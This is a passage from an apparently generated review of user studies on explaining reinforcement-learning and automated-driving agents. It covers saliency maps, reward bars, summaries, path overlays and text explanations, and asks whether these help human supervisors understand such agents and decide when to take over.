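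Al-Tamari and Kadour report that the pole swung by about 0.5 radians and that it stayed within a failure limit of about 0.21 radians, which can't both be right. The larger uncertainty is whether the approach would work for driving at all. The pendulum has four measurements and one control, and Huber notes that the surrogate models he reviewed, including decision trees, had all been tested on agents that receive such measurements rather than images. Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest leaving perception to a neural network and using a tree as a readable safety layer for path planning. They did not test that arrangement or the live display on human participants.

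## Experiments on whether people understand a learned agent

An accurate display helps a supervisor only if they learn something from it. Many experiments on what people learn have used video games, where researchers can easily train several agents and give one a known flaw. More recent experiments use simulated cars.

### Experiments with games

Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency maps on 31 students, using two agents that played Breakout. Both agents had learned by imitating an expert agent, not by trial and error. The researchers added a few pixels to the top of the screen. For one agent, these pixels encoded the expert's next move, so it could play well by relying on them. For the other, the pixels were random, so it had to learn from the ball, the paddle and the bricks. The two agents played almost identically.

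After watching ordinary videos, 11 students correctly said that the agent with random pixels had the more robust strategy, and 18 said so after watching the same videos with saliency maps. Before seeing the maps, 21 students thought the flawed agent relied on the ball, while afterwards 21 thought it relied on the hint pixels. Everyone saw the ordinary videos first, so part of the improvement may come from watching twice. The flaw was also unusually easy to show on a saliency map, because the agent relied on a fixed spot that no good player would need.

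*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared saliency maps with reward bars, which rely on reward decomposition. Its 124 participants, none of whom studied computer science, watched an RL agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four targets to attack. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the target before seeing the agent's choice and the explanation. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

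Only the group with both displays described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. The bars seem to have contributed more than the maps. People who had bars, with or without maps, scored significantly better than people who had none, while the equivalent difference for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.09). The bars also showed that the agent predicted heavy penalties for hitting its own side, although it never attacked a friendly target if it had another option. It had learned these predictions from the random moves it made during training. Eight people noticed this quirk, and all of them had seen the bars.

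Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and at three of them the group with both displays predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. Comments suggest some people with both displays tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, even though it had eight minutes for most decisions.

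Another possibility is to choose more carefully which moments people see. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards and showed 133 people short video summaries of their play. Some summaries consisted of five randomly chosen moments. An algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV chose the moments for the others, by ranking situations according to

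I(s) = highest Q-value in s − second-highest Q-value in s

and skipping any that looked too similar to one already chosen. A large gap means that the agent expects to lose a lot by taking any other action. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps, made by layer-wise relevance propagation, on top of the videos.

Participants then picked the objects that mattered most to each agent. Without saliency maps, people who had seen moments chosen by the algorithm scored 2.5 on average, and people who had seen random moments scored 1.5. With saliency maps, the scores were 2.55 and 0.73. Adding the maps made no significant difference to this task or to a second one, in which people chose the better of two agents. Most people who had the maps didn't mention them when justifying their answers. The maps seemed to help people notice that the agents attended mainly to the area around Pac-Man, but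 the resulting improvement in their written descriptions was not significant.

*Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues, 2024) condenses an agent's play even further. Here a trajectory is a sequence of game situations, not a path along a road. The software groups similar screens that occur close together, then shows one typical picture from each group, in order. In a pilot study, nine people had to match an animation of an agent's play to one of six such sequences, or to one of six full animations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the condensed and full versions in any of five games, although most participants called the condensed version useful. Nine people are too few to show that the two versions work equally well, and matching pictures requires little understanding of why the agent behaves as it does.

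The most recent game experiment is discouraging for saliency maps. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents to pursue different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people a moment from the game with an explanation and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

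| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The saliency maps used SARFA, the method that came closest to measuring why the agent chose one action over another in the parked-van example. People still did no better than guessing, and the most popular answer was wrong for each of the four goals. For example, when shown a map for the agent that was trying to die, people most often thought it wanted to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people consider important for a goal differ from those a neural network uses. The test favours explanations that cover future actions, since a saliency map describes only the next one, but people watching a moving car also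 want to know where its actions are leading.

### What a highway agent prefers

Two safe driving agents can have different priorities, such as speed or staying in one lane. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tested whether people could work out these priorities. They trained three RL agents in a simple highway simulator, viewed from above. All three lost points for collisions, but they earned different numbers of points for speed, changing lane and driving in the right-hand lane. One earned 8 points for speed, 5 for changing lane and 1 for keeping right, while another earned 1, 8 and 5.

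The COViz method shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The software forces the agent to take its second-best action, then lets it drive normally for the rest of a seven-step clip. A red rectangle represents this alternative car as its path separates from the real one's. This is much like showing two trajectory overlays, one for the chosen action and one for the second-best. The software can play out both because a simulator can be rewound, whereas a car on a real road would have to forecast them.

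In the main experiment, Amitai and colleagues analysed answers from 115 people. Each person saw four moments from each agent's driving, with one of four kinds of explanation, and judged which of two things the agent prioritised. In a second experiment, 49 people each used three of these kinds of explanation in turn.

| Explanation | Correct, 115 people | Correct, 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | Not tested |
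| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

Combining the bars with the video was significantly better than either explanation alone in both experiments. It helped most with an agent that earned points for keeping right and for changing lane. A car has to change lane to reach the right-hand side, so a video of that lane change is consistent with either reward. The bars can show which reward the agent expects, and the video shows how those expected rewards translate into driving.

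Unless the questions had more than two possible answers, guessing would be right half the time, and only the combination of explanations scored higher than that. The paper nonetheless describes both separate explanations as better than guessing.

Choosing the right moments was also harder than in Ms. Pac-Man. Amitai and colleagues first tried ranking situations by the gap between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS-DIV does. On the highway, this selected moments at which the agent could easily undo the forced action, so the two cars followed almost the same path. They switched to comparing the estimated value of the situations at the end of the two clips:

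importance = |V(end of actual clip) − V(end of alternative clip)|

This favours moments at which a different action leads to a noticeably better or worse outcome. When Amitai and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly chosen moments, all the explanations helped if the moment was informative. At less informative moments, only the combination did better than chance. A live display in a car also has to run during uninformative moments, so a supervisor may learn little from most of what it shows.

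### Where a driving agent fails

A supervisor who knows where an agent is likely to crash may not need to know its priorities. In *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (2025), Gros, Groß and colleagues tested a tool for experts who inspect an agent before deployment. They adapted Racetrack, a standard planning problem in which a car moves across a grid and can change its speed by one square per move in each direction. Their version adds traffic, as well as patches of ice, sand and broken road that can make the car slide, stop or damage its tyres. A navigation program chooses the streets, and an agent trained by deep Q-learning, a form of RL, drives.

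The tool shows what happened over many recorded runs, without examining the neural network. It classes a moment as critical if the car will crash within D moves unless its speed or direction changes. At each position on the map, it draws rings for D = 0 (a crash), 1, 2 and 3, coloured by how often each kind of moment occurred there. A user who sees a strongly coloured ring for D = 1 can open the runs it represents and check whether the agent avoided a crash by its own driving or by luck.

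The study involved 68 students. Half used the full tool, and the other half had only recordings of the runs, without the map of critical moments or the details of speed and acceleration. Both groups first had 20 minutes to classify seven situations, for example as an avoidable accident or as a near miss that the agent had prevented. The group with the tool did better on most questions, but none of the differences was significant. The paper's introduction still lists better classification as a finding.

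The participants then had 30 minutes to find and explain an example of each kind of situation. The group that used the tool gave about 15% more correct examples and correctly explained 90% of them, 22% better than the other group. The groups differed significantly in both the number of correct examples and the number with correct explanations. Some of this advantage must come from faster searching, because the tool marks critical moments in red and the recordings did not. Faster searching is useful to an inspector, but Gros and colleagues never asked participants to predict what the agent would do on a map they hadn't seen, so the study can't show whether they learned anything that would help them supervise the agent.

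New situations are the subject of Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. Their explanations are example images, or prototypes, one for each type of action: accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right. A network compares its internal description of the current scene with its description of each example, using the similarity

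log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between the two descriptions and ε is a small constant. The similarity is high when d is near zero and approaches zero as the scene becomes less like the example. The network calculates its action from these similarities, so the examples are part of the decision, like the concepts in CW-Net.

Vamshi and Yang tested the examples with an RL agent on CarRacing, a simple driving game. One group of 25 people saw the examples. Another 25 learned only that the car had practised in millions of simulations and was trying to finish the track as fast as possible. Both groups rated how safely the car would drive in 20 scenes. The car drove safely in the ten ordinary scenes but failed in the other ten, which had unfamiliar roads and red obstacles.

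The groups gave similar ratings to the ordinary scenes. In the unfamiliar ones, people who had seen the examples gave lower, more accurate safety ratings. A supervisor needs to make this judgement, but the evidence that the examples improve it is weak. Vamshi and Yang give no significance test for the difference. The other group was also told about millions of simulations, which may have made them overconfident. More importantly, every unfamiliar scene ended in failure, so a person who distrusted anything strange would have scored well without understanding the agent. A better test would include strange scenes that the agent handles safely.

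### The formats people prefer

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, compared four ways of presenting the same driving rules. They wanted to learn about explanations for RL agents, but the car in their highway simulator followed a decision tree they picked from 200 policies specified by people. All four explanations were therefore complete and correct: the tree itself, a paragraph of text generated from it, a simplified and indented version of the text, and a short program of if-else statements.

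The 231 participants first watched a one-minute video of the car, which ended in either a crash or a successful finish. They then watched four eight-second clips and predicted the car's next few actions, such as moving right and speeding up, by choosing from five options. Afterwards they repeated the task with one of the explanations in front of them. The researchers scored the change as

score = Σ c_after · δ_after − Σ c_before · δ_before

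where the sums run over the four questions, δ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Somebody who was wrong with a confidence of 0.6 and then right with a confidence of 0.8 gains 0.8 + 0.6, or 1.4 points. The score can also rise without any new understanding, because a person who was right both times gains 0.4 by raising their confidence from 0.4 to 0.8.

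Counting correct answers avoids this problem, and people given the tree did best on that measure. After adjusting for how well people did without an explanation, those with the tree answered about 1.1 more of the four questions correctly than those with the basic text, and about 1.3 more than those with the simplified text. The tree's advantage over the simplified text was smaller among people with little computer science experience, so part of it may depend on familiarity with such diagrams.

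Participants nevertheless rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program. They also found the program harder to use than the other three formats. Seeing the car crash in the opening video made people like the agent less but had no detectable effect on how well they used the explanation. None of the formats had a significant effect on trust.

Amitai and colleagues found a similar mismatch in highway driving. Of the 49 people who tried all three explanations, 26 ranked the combination last, although it had produced the most correct answers. Some participants found it confusing. The COViz videos alone produced the fewest correct answers, but 28 of the 49 ranked them first. In the main experiment, people who saw only the videos also gave the fewest correct answers and reported the highest average satisfaction, although the differences in satisfaction were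 not significant.

People are poor judges of their own understanding in games too. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well participants thought they understood an explanation and how often they answered correctly. People who were more confident in an answer were more likely to be correct when the explanation was the training videos, but less likely when it was the sentence naming the next action. In Pierson's thesis, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, 232 people answered questions about Ms. Pac-Man agents. Explanations built from data about the agents' play led to more correct answers than video summaries did, and people's reported trust did not directly correlate with their performance.

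Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation and use ratings only as a complement. The highway experiments support this view. A company that chose its display by customer preference would probably have picked the simplified text or the videos without the bars. Preferences still matter, because drivers may ignore or switch off a display they find tiring, but the company would have to test separately whether the popular display helped drivers.

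### Deciding when to take over

*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) comes closer to the supervisor's job by asking people when they would take control. In its mathematical model, a human can take over from an agent at any step and then drives for h steps before the agent resumes. Each takeover carries a penalty c, because an agent that people keep interrupting is not much use. Taking over is worthwhile only if it raises the expected return by more than c. For example, if the expected return before the penalty is 6 without a takeover and 9 with one, taking over is worthwhile when c is 2 but not when c is 4.

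A human supervisor can't calculate these values and has to judge from experience where the agent drives badly. Menkes and colleagues propose giving people this experience in advance by showing them a video summary of the agent's driving. They argue that it may not be practical to explain every situation in real time and expect the user to decide immediately whether to intervene.

To choose the summary, their software trains a simple model on the drives in a candidate summary and tests how well it predicts the agent's actions in other drives:

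Score = average of log P(a | s)

Here P(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to the action a that the agent took in situation s. A model that always gave that action a probability of 1 would score 0, and worse predictions score lower. The software then searches for a high-scoring summary by repeatedly recombining the best candidates. The idea is that a person may learn from the drives in roughly the way the model does.

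The researchers trained an agent by deep Q-learning in the same highway simulator that Amitai and colleagues used, then gave it a flaw. It drove as trained in three of the four lanes, but in the leftmost lane a crude policy replaced the learned one and either only sped up or only slowed down. The 160 participants watched a summary of five drives, with either a high or a low score. They then saw ten pairs of clips, each paused partway through, and chose the clip in which they would take over. Five pairs had a correct answer, because one clip stopped just before the agent drove badly.

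People who had seen a high-scoring summary chose correctly more often (p = 0.02) and were more likely to identify the left lane as the problem. This is evidence that a good summary teaches people more than a poor one about where an agent needs help. The experiment did not test live explanations, so it can't show whether summaries work better than they do. It also had no group without a summary, so part of the difference may have arisen because poor summaries misled people.

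The game experiments give some support to the claim that people can't read an explanation in time. Anderson and colleagues' participants sometimes needed more than eight minutes to deal with saliency maps and reward bars. Towers and colleagues' participants typically took 14 minutes to complete a survey with 16 questions about goals. They probably spent well under a minute on each question, which is still too slow for a supervisor who has a few seconds to prevent a crash.

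But those explanations were complicated. Anderson and colleagues' agent had four possible targets and six types of reward, so its explanations had 24 bars, plus saliency maps. A driver can probably take in a line on the road, or a phrase such as "approaching stopped vehicle", much faster. None of these experiments tested such a simple display under time pressure, so they don't justify giving up on live explanations in general.

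Summaries can miss rare failures, because the score is an average over many situations and one failure hardly affects it. If the simple model gives the right action a probability of 0.9 in each of 1,000 situations, the score is about −0.105. If the model instead gives a probability of only 0.01 to one dangerous action that the agent takes, the score falls to about −0.110. Including a drive that warned people about that action would barely improve the score, so the software would be unlikely to choose it. The flaw in the experiment affected a whole lane, so it was much easier for a summary to include.

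Menkes and colleagues note that people gain little from learning to predict harmless behaviour, such as repeated lane changes on an empty road. They suggest that a summary might concentrate on situations in which the outcomes of different actions are uncertain, and propose another score intended to favour complex situations. The experiment on takeovers tested only the score for overall prediction. In a pilot study, they found that people who saw a collision in a summary tended to associate it with other collision scenes, regardless of the speeds and lane changes involved, so a memorable crash might distract people from subtler signs of trouble.

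A supervisor also has to remember the summary, perhaps hours later, and recognise the situation when it arises. A live display could help. If the supervisor knows from the summary that the agent drives badly in the left lane, a trajectory overlay could show them that it is about to move there. To test this, researchers would need to compare people with a summary, a live display, both or neither, in clips that run until the participant takes over.

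### Answering questions and supervising a car

The driving experiments differ in how much they asked people to do without help.

| Experiment | What drove the car | When people saw the explanation | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amitai and colleagues | Three agents trained by RL | Before and during the questions | Judge which reward the agent valued more |
| Tambwekar and Gombolay | A decision tree specified by a person | During the questions | Predict the next few actions |
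| Gros and colleagues | An agent trained by RL | During the questions | Classify, find and explain crashes and near-crashes |
| Vamshi and Yang | An agent trained by RL | During the questions | Rate how safely the car would drive |
| Menkes and colleagues | An agent trained by RL, with a planted flaw | Beforehand | Choose which of two paused clips needed a takeover |

With Tambwekar and Gombolay's tree, participants could follow the branches for each clip without remembering any of the rules. That is a reasonable way to test a display that will always be in the car, if the supervisor has time to use it. Menkes and colleagues' participants had to answer from memory, so their answers are better evidence of a lasting mental model.

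Nobody in these five experiments had to steer or brake, and the shortest reported time limit was 20 minutes for seven questions. Drivers in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* took about three seconds just to press a button to leave automated driving. A person who can predict an agent perfectly when given a minute might still react too slowly to help in an emergency.

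Even without time pressure, the task is easier when people are asked a question, because they know there is something to judge. Failures are also far more common in an experiment than on the road. In Vamshi and Yang's study, the car failed in half of the scenes. Suppose a supervisor recognises 90% of failures and wrongly suspects 10% of safe moments. They would get 90% of the answers right in such a test, but on a road where one moment in 1,000 leads to a failure, they would take over needlessly more than 100 times for every failure they caught. Menkes and colleagues' design can't detect a tendency to suspect safe moments, because participants had to choose exactly one clip from each pair.

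Participants in these experiments could also give the display their full attention, whereas a supervisor has to watch the traffic too. A supervisor who has learned that the agent fails in the left lane must still notice the car moving there, recognize that this time is dangerous, and take over before it crashes.

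## Video, survey and passenger studies of what a display should contain

A live display has room for only a few things, so designers have to decide what a person in the car most needs to see. Researchers have mostly studied this with videos and surveys. Participants imagine they are riding in an automated car, watch a drive with some kind of explanation, and then rate it or answer questions. The method is cheap and lets researchers change the display while keeping the drive the same. None of the studies below reports that an RL-trained agent was driving. The cars were mostly simulated, or had human drivers whose driving the researchers presented as automated.

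### Objects, predictions and planned paths

Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues (2019), in *I Drive — You Trust*, compared how experts and other people think automated cars work. They used the comparison to design an explanation of what the car had just done, which a passenger may want when the car does something unexpected. Their prototype screen had nine elements: recognised objects, their predicted movement, the car's own predicted movement, its route, its sensors, the sensors' range, the surroundings, the road infrastructure and other context. They interviewed eight people and ran a study with 16.

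The recognised objects and their predicted movement mattered most for understanding a situation, and participants' situation awareness rose significantly after they saw the explanation. With so few participants, the ranking is only a starting point for designers. The before-and-after comparison also can't show whether a simpler display, with fewer than the nine elements, would have worked as well.

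A display can take the recognised objects almost directly from the car's perception software. In semantic segmentation, a network assigns every pixel of an image to a class, such as pedestrian, vehicle or signpost. Colouring the pixels by class shows a passenger what the network has detected, and a pedestrian left uncoloured is one it has missed. The coloured image looks rather like a saliency map, but colour on a pedestrian doesn't show that the pedestrian affected the car's decision.

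*Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it matters where the segmentation colours appear. In the first study, 32 people watched five versions of a simulated city drive. One had no colours. The other four showed colours either on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard or on the road scene itself, as in an augmented-reality head-up display, and coloured either moving road users alone or signposts as well.

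Participants rated their own awareness higher when colours on the road scene marked both road users and signposts, averaging 19.6 on the SART scale, compared with 16.9 for the same information on the tablet and 16.3 without a display. Trust averaged 5.2, 4.7 and 4.3 respectively, although the difference between the road-scene colours and no display was not quite significant (p = 0.051). Participants also reported less mental effort with the colours than with the tablet.

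Adding signposts lowered the tablet's average usability score from 64 to 63 but raised the road-scene version's from 74 to 78. Colley and colleagues suggest that people using the tablet had to match each extra shape with an object outside. How much content people can use therefore seems to depend partly on where it is displayed. The study measured awareness only through self-ratings.

A larger experiment added predictions and a planned path. For *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (2022), Colley, Rädler and colleagues filmed a drive through the centre of Ulm, Germany, from the passenger seat of a car with a human driver. They showed the video online to 216 people in the United States and told them the car was highly automated. Eight groups of about 27 people each saw a different combination of the three displays, including one group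 that saw none.

The detection display coloured the objects that a trained network had found. The prediction display put arrows in front of other vehicles and a circle above each pedestrian, coloured by another network's estimate of whether that person would cross. The third display, a trajectory overlay, showed the car's own path with similar arrows. The researchers drew all the arrows by hand and made them bluer where the car was supposedly more certain and pinker where it was less certain.

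| Display | Rating | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Mental workload, 1 to 20 | 9.89 | 12.40 |
| Predictions | Visual clutter, 1 to 7 | 2.53 | 4.16 |
| Predictions | Car's recognition of pedestrians, 1 to 7 | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| Predictions | Car's steering, 1 to 7 | 5.99 | 5.64 |
| Planned path | Trust, 1 to 5 | 3.54 | 3.11 |

All these differences were significant. People who saw the predictions judged the car's steering to be worse, even though every group watched the same drive. Overall self-rated awareness did not differ significantly between the groups, and almost no combination of displays scored significantly better than the plain video on any measure.

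Colley and colleagues found that showing the planned path had no significant effect on how clear participants said the car's next action was. This somewhat weakens the case for trajectory overlays, which are supposed to show people what the car will do next. Perhaps the next action was usually obvious in the study's single, slow city drive.

The path overlay may also need to be shown with coloured objects. Participants who saw the planned path without coloured objects found the reasons for the car's behaviour less clear than those who saw neither, while those who saw both found the reasons clearer. This is plausible because a path alone doesn't show what the car has detected. But the result came from one of dozens of statistical tests in the experiment (p = 0.023), so it needs to be replicated.

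Wiegand and colleagues' participants found predicted movement among the most useful elements, but it was the least popular one in Colley and colleagues' study. The timing may explain much of the difference. Wiegand and colleagues explained something the car had already done, so people could consult the predictions with a particular question in mind. The Ulm video continuously showed predictions for a whole street of pedestrians, and some were wrong. Colley and colleagues suspect that people kept comparing the predictions with their own guesses about who would cross, which would add to their workload.

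Colley and colleagues nevertheless recommend offering all three displays together and letting users turn each on or off. They argue that the clutter did not significantly worsen workload or trust. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that predictions raised workload and the planned path lowered trust. Letting users turn displays off is easier to defend.

In *Little Road Driving HUD* (2021), Currano and colleagues compared a complex head-up display, a minimal one and none at all. No version was best for everyone. The results varied with how much was happening in the scene and with participants' self-reported driving style, so the researchers concluded that a display should adapt to both. But if an adaptive display sometimes leaves out pedestrians to reduce clutter, a supervisor can no longer take a missing highlight to mean that the car has failed to detect someone.

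### Text and questions

Text can say things that are hard to draw, such as why a particular pedestrian matters. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) surveyed 340 US drivers to find out how much the text should say. They watched six simulated drives, of 30 to 45 seconds each, in which an automated car did something puzzling. In one, the car stopped abruptly and waited, and then a pedestrian emerged from behind a bus.

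The explanations followed the three levels of situation awareness. For the pedestrian behind the bus, the perception version reported only that the car had detected a running pedestrian. The comprehension version added that the pedestrian intended to cross, and the projection version also gave a 90% risk of hitting a pedestrian. Some groups only read the text, others also heard a synthetic voice read it, and a control group had no explanation. The video stopped midway through each drive, and participants answered three multiple-choice questions modelled on SAGAT, one for each level.

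All three versions led to significantly better answers than no explanation, and differences between the groups accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. But the longer versions were not significantly better than the shortest. Adding the voice helped a little. Most of the benefit seems to have come from naming the object that had made the car act.

Part of that benefit may come from participants reading the answers in the text. The perception question in the training example asked which road user was in front of the car, and the perception text in the experiment identified objects of this kind. Someone who had read "pedestrian" a few seconds earlier could answer without finding the pedestrian in the scene. The text is still useful if the pedestrian is behind a bus, but correct answers don't show that it directed people's attention to the road.

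Trust and workload followed a different pattern from the scores. The comprehension version produced the highest trust and was the only one to raise it significantly above the control group's. It also produced a significantly higher workload than either the perception version or no explanation. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that workload rose because people were working to interpret the information. They also think that most people could infer the risk from the pedestrian's intention, which would make the projection text redundant. Participants who only read the text were less satisfied with the projection version, the longest, than with the shorter ones, but adding a voice made it more satisfying.

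These experiments used sentences, so the survey's "visual" condition provides little evidence about whether a picture can convey the same information. The participants also had nothing else to do while they read.

Another approach is to let people ask for the information they want. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) first showed 17 people videos of ordinary drives, near-crashes and crashes, and invited them to question the car through a chat window, where a hidden researcher typed the answers. The videos came from a large study of human drivers, but participants believed the car was automated.

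They asked more than 300 questions. About 16% concerned the car's status and surroundings, such as whether it had seen another vehicle trying to merge. A display of detected objects could answer many of these. But about 19% challenged the car's decisions, 24% sought reassurance or a remedy after something had gone wrong, and 23% asked what automated cars can do and how they work. A fixed picture of the present scene would help little with these questions. For example, "How often can you detect road signs?" needs a global explanation.

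Molaei and colleagues then tested whether answers improved understanding. A new group of 83 people watched videos of six crashes and near-crashes, again with human drivers. Some only watched, while others also read a fixed written explanation, asked a language model questions, or did both. After each video, everyone took a multiple-choice quiz about what had happened.

| Explanation | Median quiz score |
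|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Questions and answers | 58.3 |
| Fixed text | 65.1 |
| Fixed text with questions and answers | 65.1 |

A chat that began with the fixed explanation improved comprehension over watching the video alone, but not significantly more than the fixed explanation did by itself. The chat without that explanation made no significant difference. People often didn't ask what they needed to know. Only 42% of the questions from those who had just the chat were directly about what was happening in the video. The language model answered questions about the event correctly 95% of the time, so wrong answers were not the main problem.

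The chat might help more with general knowledge. People who had both kinds of explanation scored a median of 68 on a test about AI and automated driving, compared with 64 for people who had only watched, but the difference was not significant. The language model, an older version of GPT-3, correctly answered only about 50 to 60% of the more general questions.

The quiz probably favoured the fixed text, because Molaei and colleagues produced both from the same expert notes. The notes also described human mistakes. In one exchange, the model's explanation for the car getting too close to the vehicle ahead was that its attention was on communication, which seems to describe a driver using a phone. Participants may have understood the event better without learning anything true about an automated car. No participant saw a graphic display, so the study can't show whether text is better than a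 picture. Its most useful lesson for designers is that supervisors should get important information without having to think of the right question first.

### Wrong and over-detailed explanations

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it matters when a car drives well but explains itself badly. The study used short driving-simulator videos in which the car explained its actions through text on the dashboard and a matching voice. Each of the 232 participants saw nine scenes in three versions each. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, one version explained this correctly, another gave the right action but the wrong reason (a cyclist), and the third also gave the wrong action, such as merging right because of a cyclist. The car's driving was lawful, safe and identical in all three versions.

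| Average response | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car, 0 to 10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, 0 to 10 | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving, 0 to 10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Every difference between the versions was significant. People disliked the wrong explanations and also lost confidence in the car's driving, even though it had not changed. Their confidence fell further if acting on the false description would have caused a crash. Seeing three versions of each scene probably drew attention to the explanations, and Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why participants rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important to their choices than the car's driving.

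Whether the participants made a mistake depends on where such an explanation comes from. If the display takes the word "cyclist" from the same perception system that guides the car, the error reveals a fault that could cause a bad driving decision. If a separate language model wrote the sentence, the driving may be fine. A passenger cannot tell which system produced the explanation. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the explanation and the driving, to reassure people that the car can still drive when its explanations fail, but that reassurance could be false if the explanation comes from the system that guides the car.

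Designers could also make errors less visible by keeping explanations vague. If a car announces only a "vehicle", passengers can't tell whether it has confused a van with a bus. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested this idea on 39 people who rode as passengers in a virtual-reality driving simulator. The car followed a fixed route and explained itself aloud. On one ride, the explanations used vague terms such as "road user" and "traffic sign". On the other two, they were specific, and the researchers inserted errors into 1 of 22 explanations on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. For example, the car said a traffic light was switched off when it was green. None of the errors affected the driving.

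| Average response | Vague | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety, 1 to 7 | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety, 1 to 7 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over, 1 to 7 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses when confused, anxious or unsafe | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

People did not feel safer with vague explanations than with specific ones that had few errors. Explanations with frequent errors made people more anxious than either of these. They also made people want to take over more than the vague explanations did, but not significantly more than the specific ones with few errors. Each type of explanation was tested on a different route through the same simulated town, so differences in traffic may explain some of the results.

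The averages don't show how vague explanations can mislead passengers. In the comments, one participant thought general words such as "vehicle" showed a better understanding of the surroundings because they were correct, but Omeiza and colleagues had chosen those words to conceal any errors. Others found the vague explanations hard to understand, and some passengers complained that even the specific ones were repetitive. More detail is useful only if it is mostly right and relevant to what the car is doing. Passengers gain little from learning whether an obstacle is a van or a bus, while "red light" is much more informative than "traffic sign".

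### Whether a display should lower trust

Colley and colleagues regard the lower ratings in the Ulm experiment as a good sign. Their participants had only a moderate interest in automated cars and probably knew little about how they work, yet rated the car at least as highly without a display as with one. Colley and colleagues conclude that the participants trusted the car too much. In their view, flickering colours and wrong predictions gave viewers a more realistic idea of the technology. They doubt that manufacturers would show customers such unflattering displays, and suggest using them to educate the public.

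The argument is reasonable for the pedestrian predictions, which came from a real network and exposed real errors. It is weaker for the planned path, which the researchers drew by hand on a video of a human driving. The path therefore couldn't reveal any planner's faults, but it still lowered trust. Participants may have reacted to the pink sections, whose uncertainty the researchers had invented, or simply disliked the arrows. Colley and colleagues suggest a possible halo effect, in which a poor impression of the display spreads to the car. This would also explain why people rated identical steering lower.

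An experiment can separate these explanations only if its cars differ in how well they drive. Suppose that without a display people give both a good car and a bad car 4 out of 5 for trust. If a display lowers both ratings to 3, it has made people more suspicious but no better at telling the cars apart, whereas if it lowers only the bad car's rating, to 2, it has helped them tell the cars apart. The driving was always sound in the Ulm video and in both experiments on wrong explanations, so a fall in average trust can't show that people had become better judges of a car's driving.

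What a display should show also depends on the person's role. Omeiza and colleagues point out that showing detection errors could help a remote operator recognise when to take control and help developers improve the perception system. A passenger who can't do anything about the errors may only become anxious. A company that tests a display only on passengers might therefore remove information that a test driver or other supervisor needs.

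These studies also had different aims from a supervisor's. In both of their experiments, Colley and colleagues expected passengers with better awareness to be *less* inclined to take over from the automation. That is sensible for a car that drives well, but a test driver's display also has to make timely takeovers more likely when the car drives badly.

None of these experiments measured an intervention. Kaufman and colleagues showed people a video and then asked whether they would prefer to take control if the situation were real. The participants had no steering wheel and no deadline for answering. Omeiza and colleagues' passengers sat behind a steering wheel but could not use it to drive during the three rides. They could only press a button on it when they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. The number of presses was weakly correlated with anxiety (0.31) and not significantly correlated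 with the wish to take over (0.15), so it is a poor indicator of whether those passengers would have taken control.

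## Simulator experiments on taking over control

In a driving simulator, researchers can make an automated car drive at a pedestrian and measure whether the person in the driver's seat steers or brakes in time. In most of these experiments, the car issues a takeover request and researchers study the driver's response. But a car that hasn't detected the pedestrian won't issue a request, so the driver has to notice the failure without a warning. A live display would be especially valuable then if it made the failure easier to see.

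### Six failures without a warning

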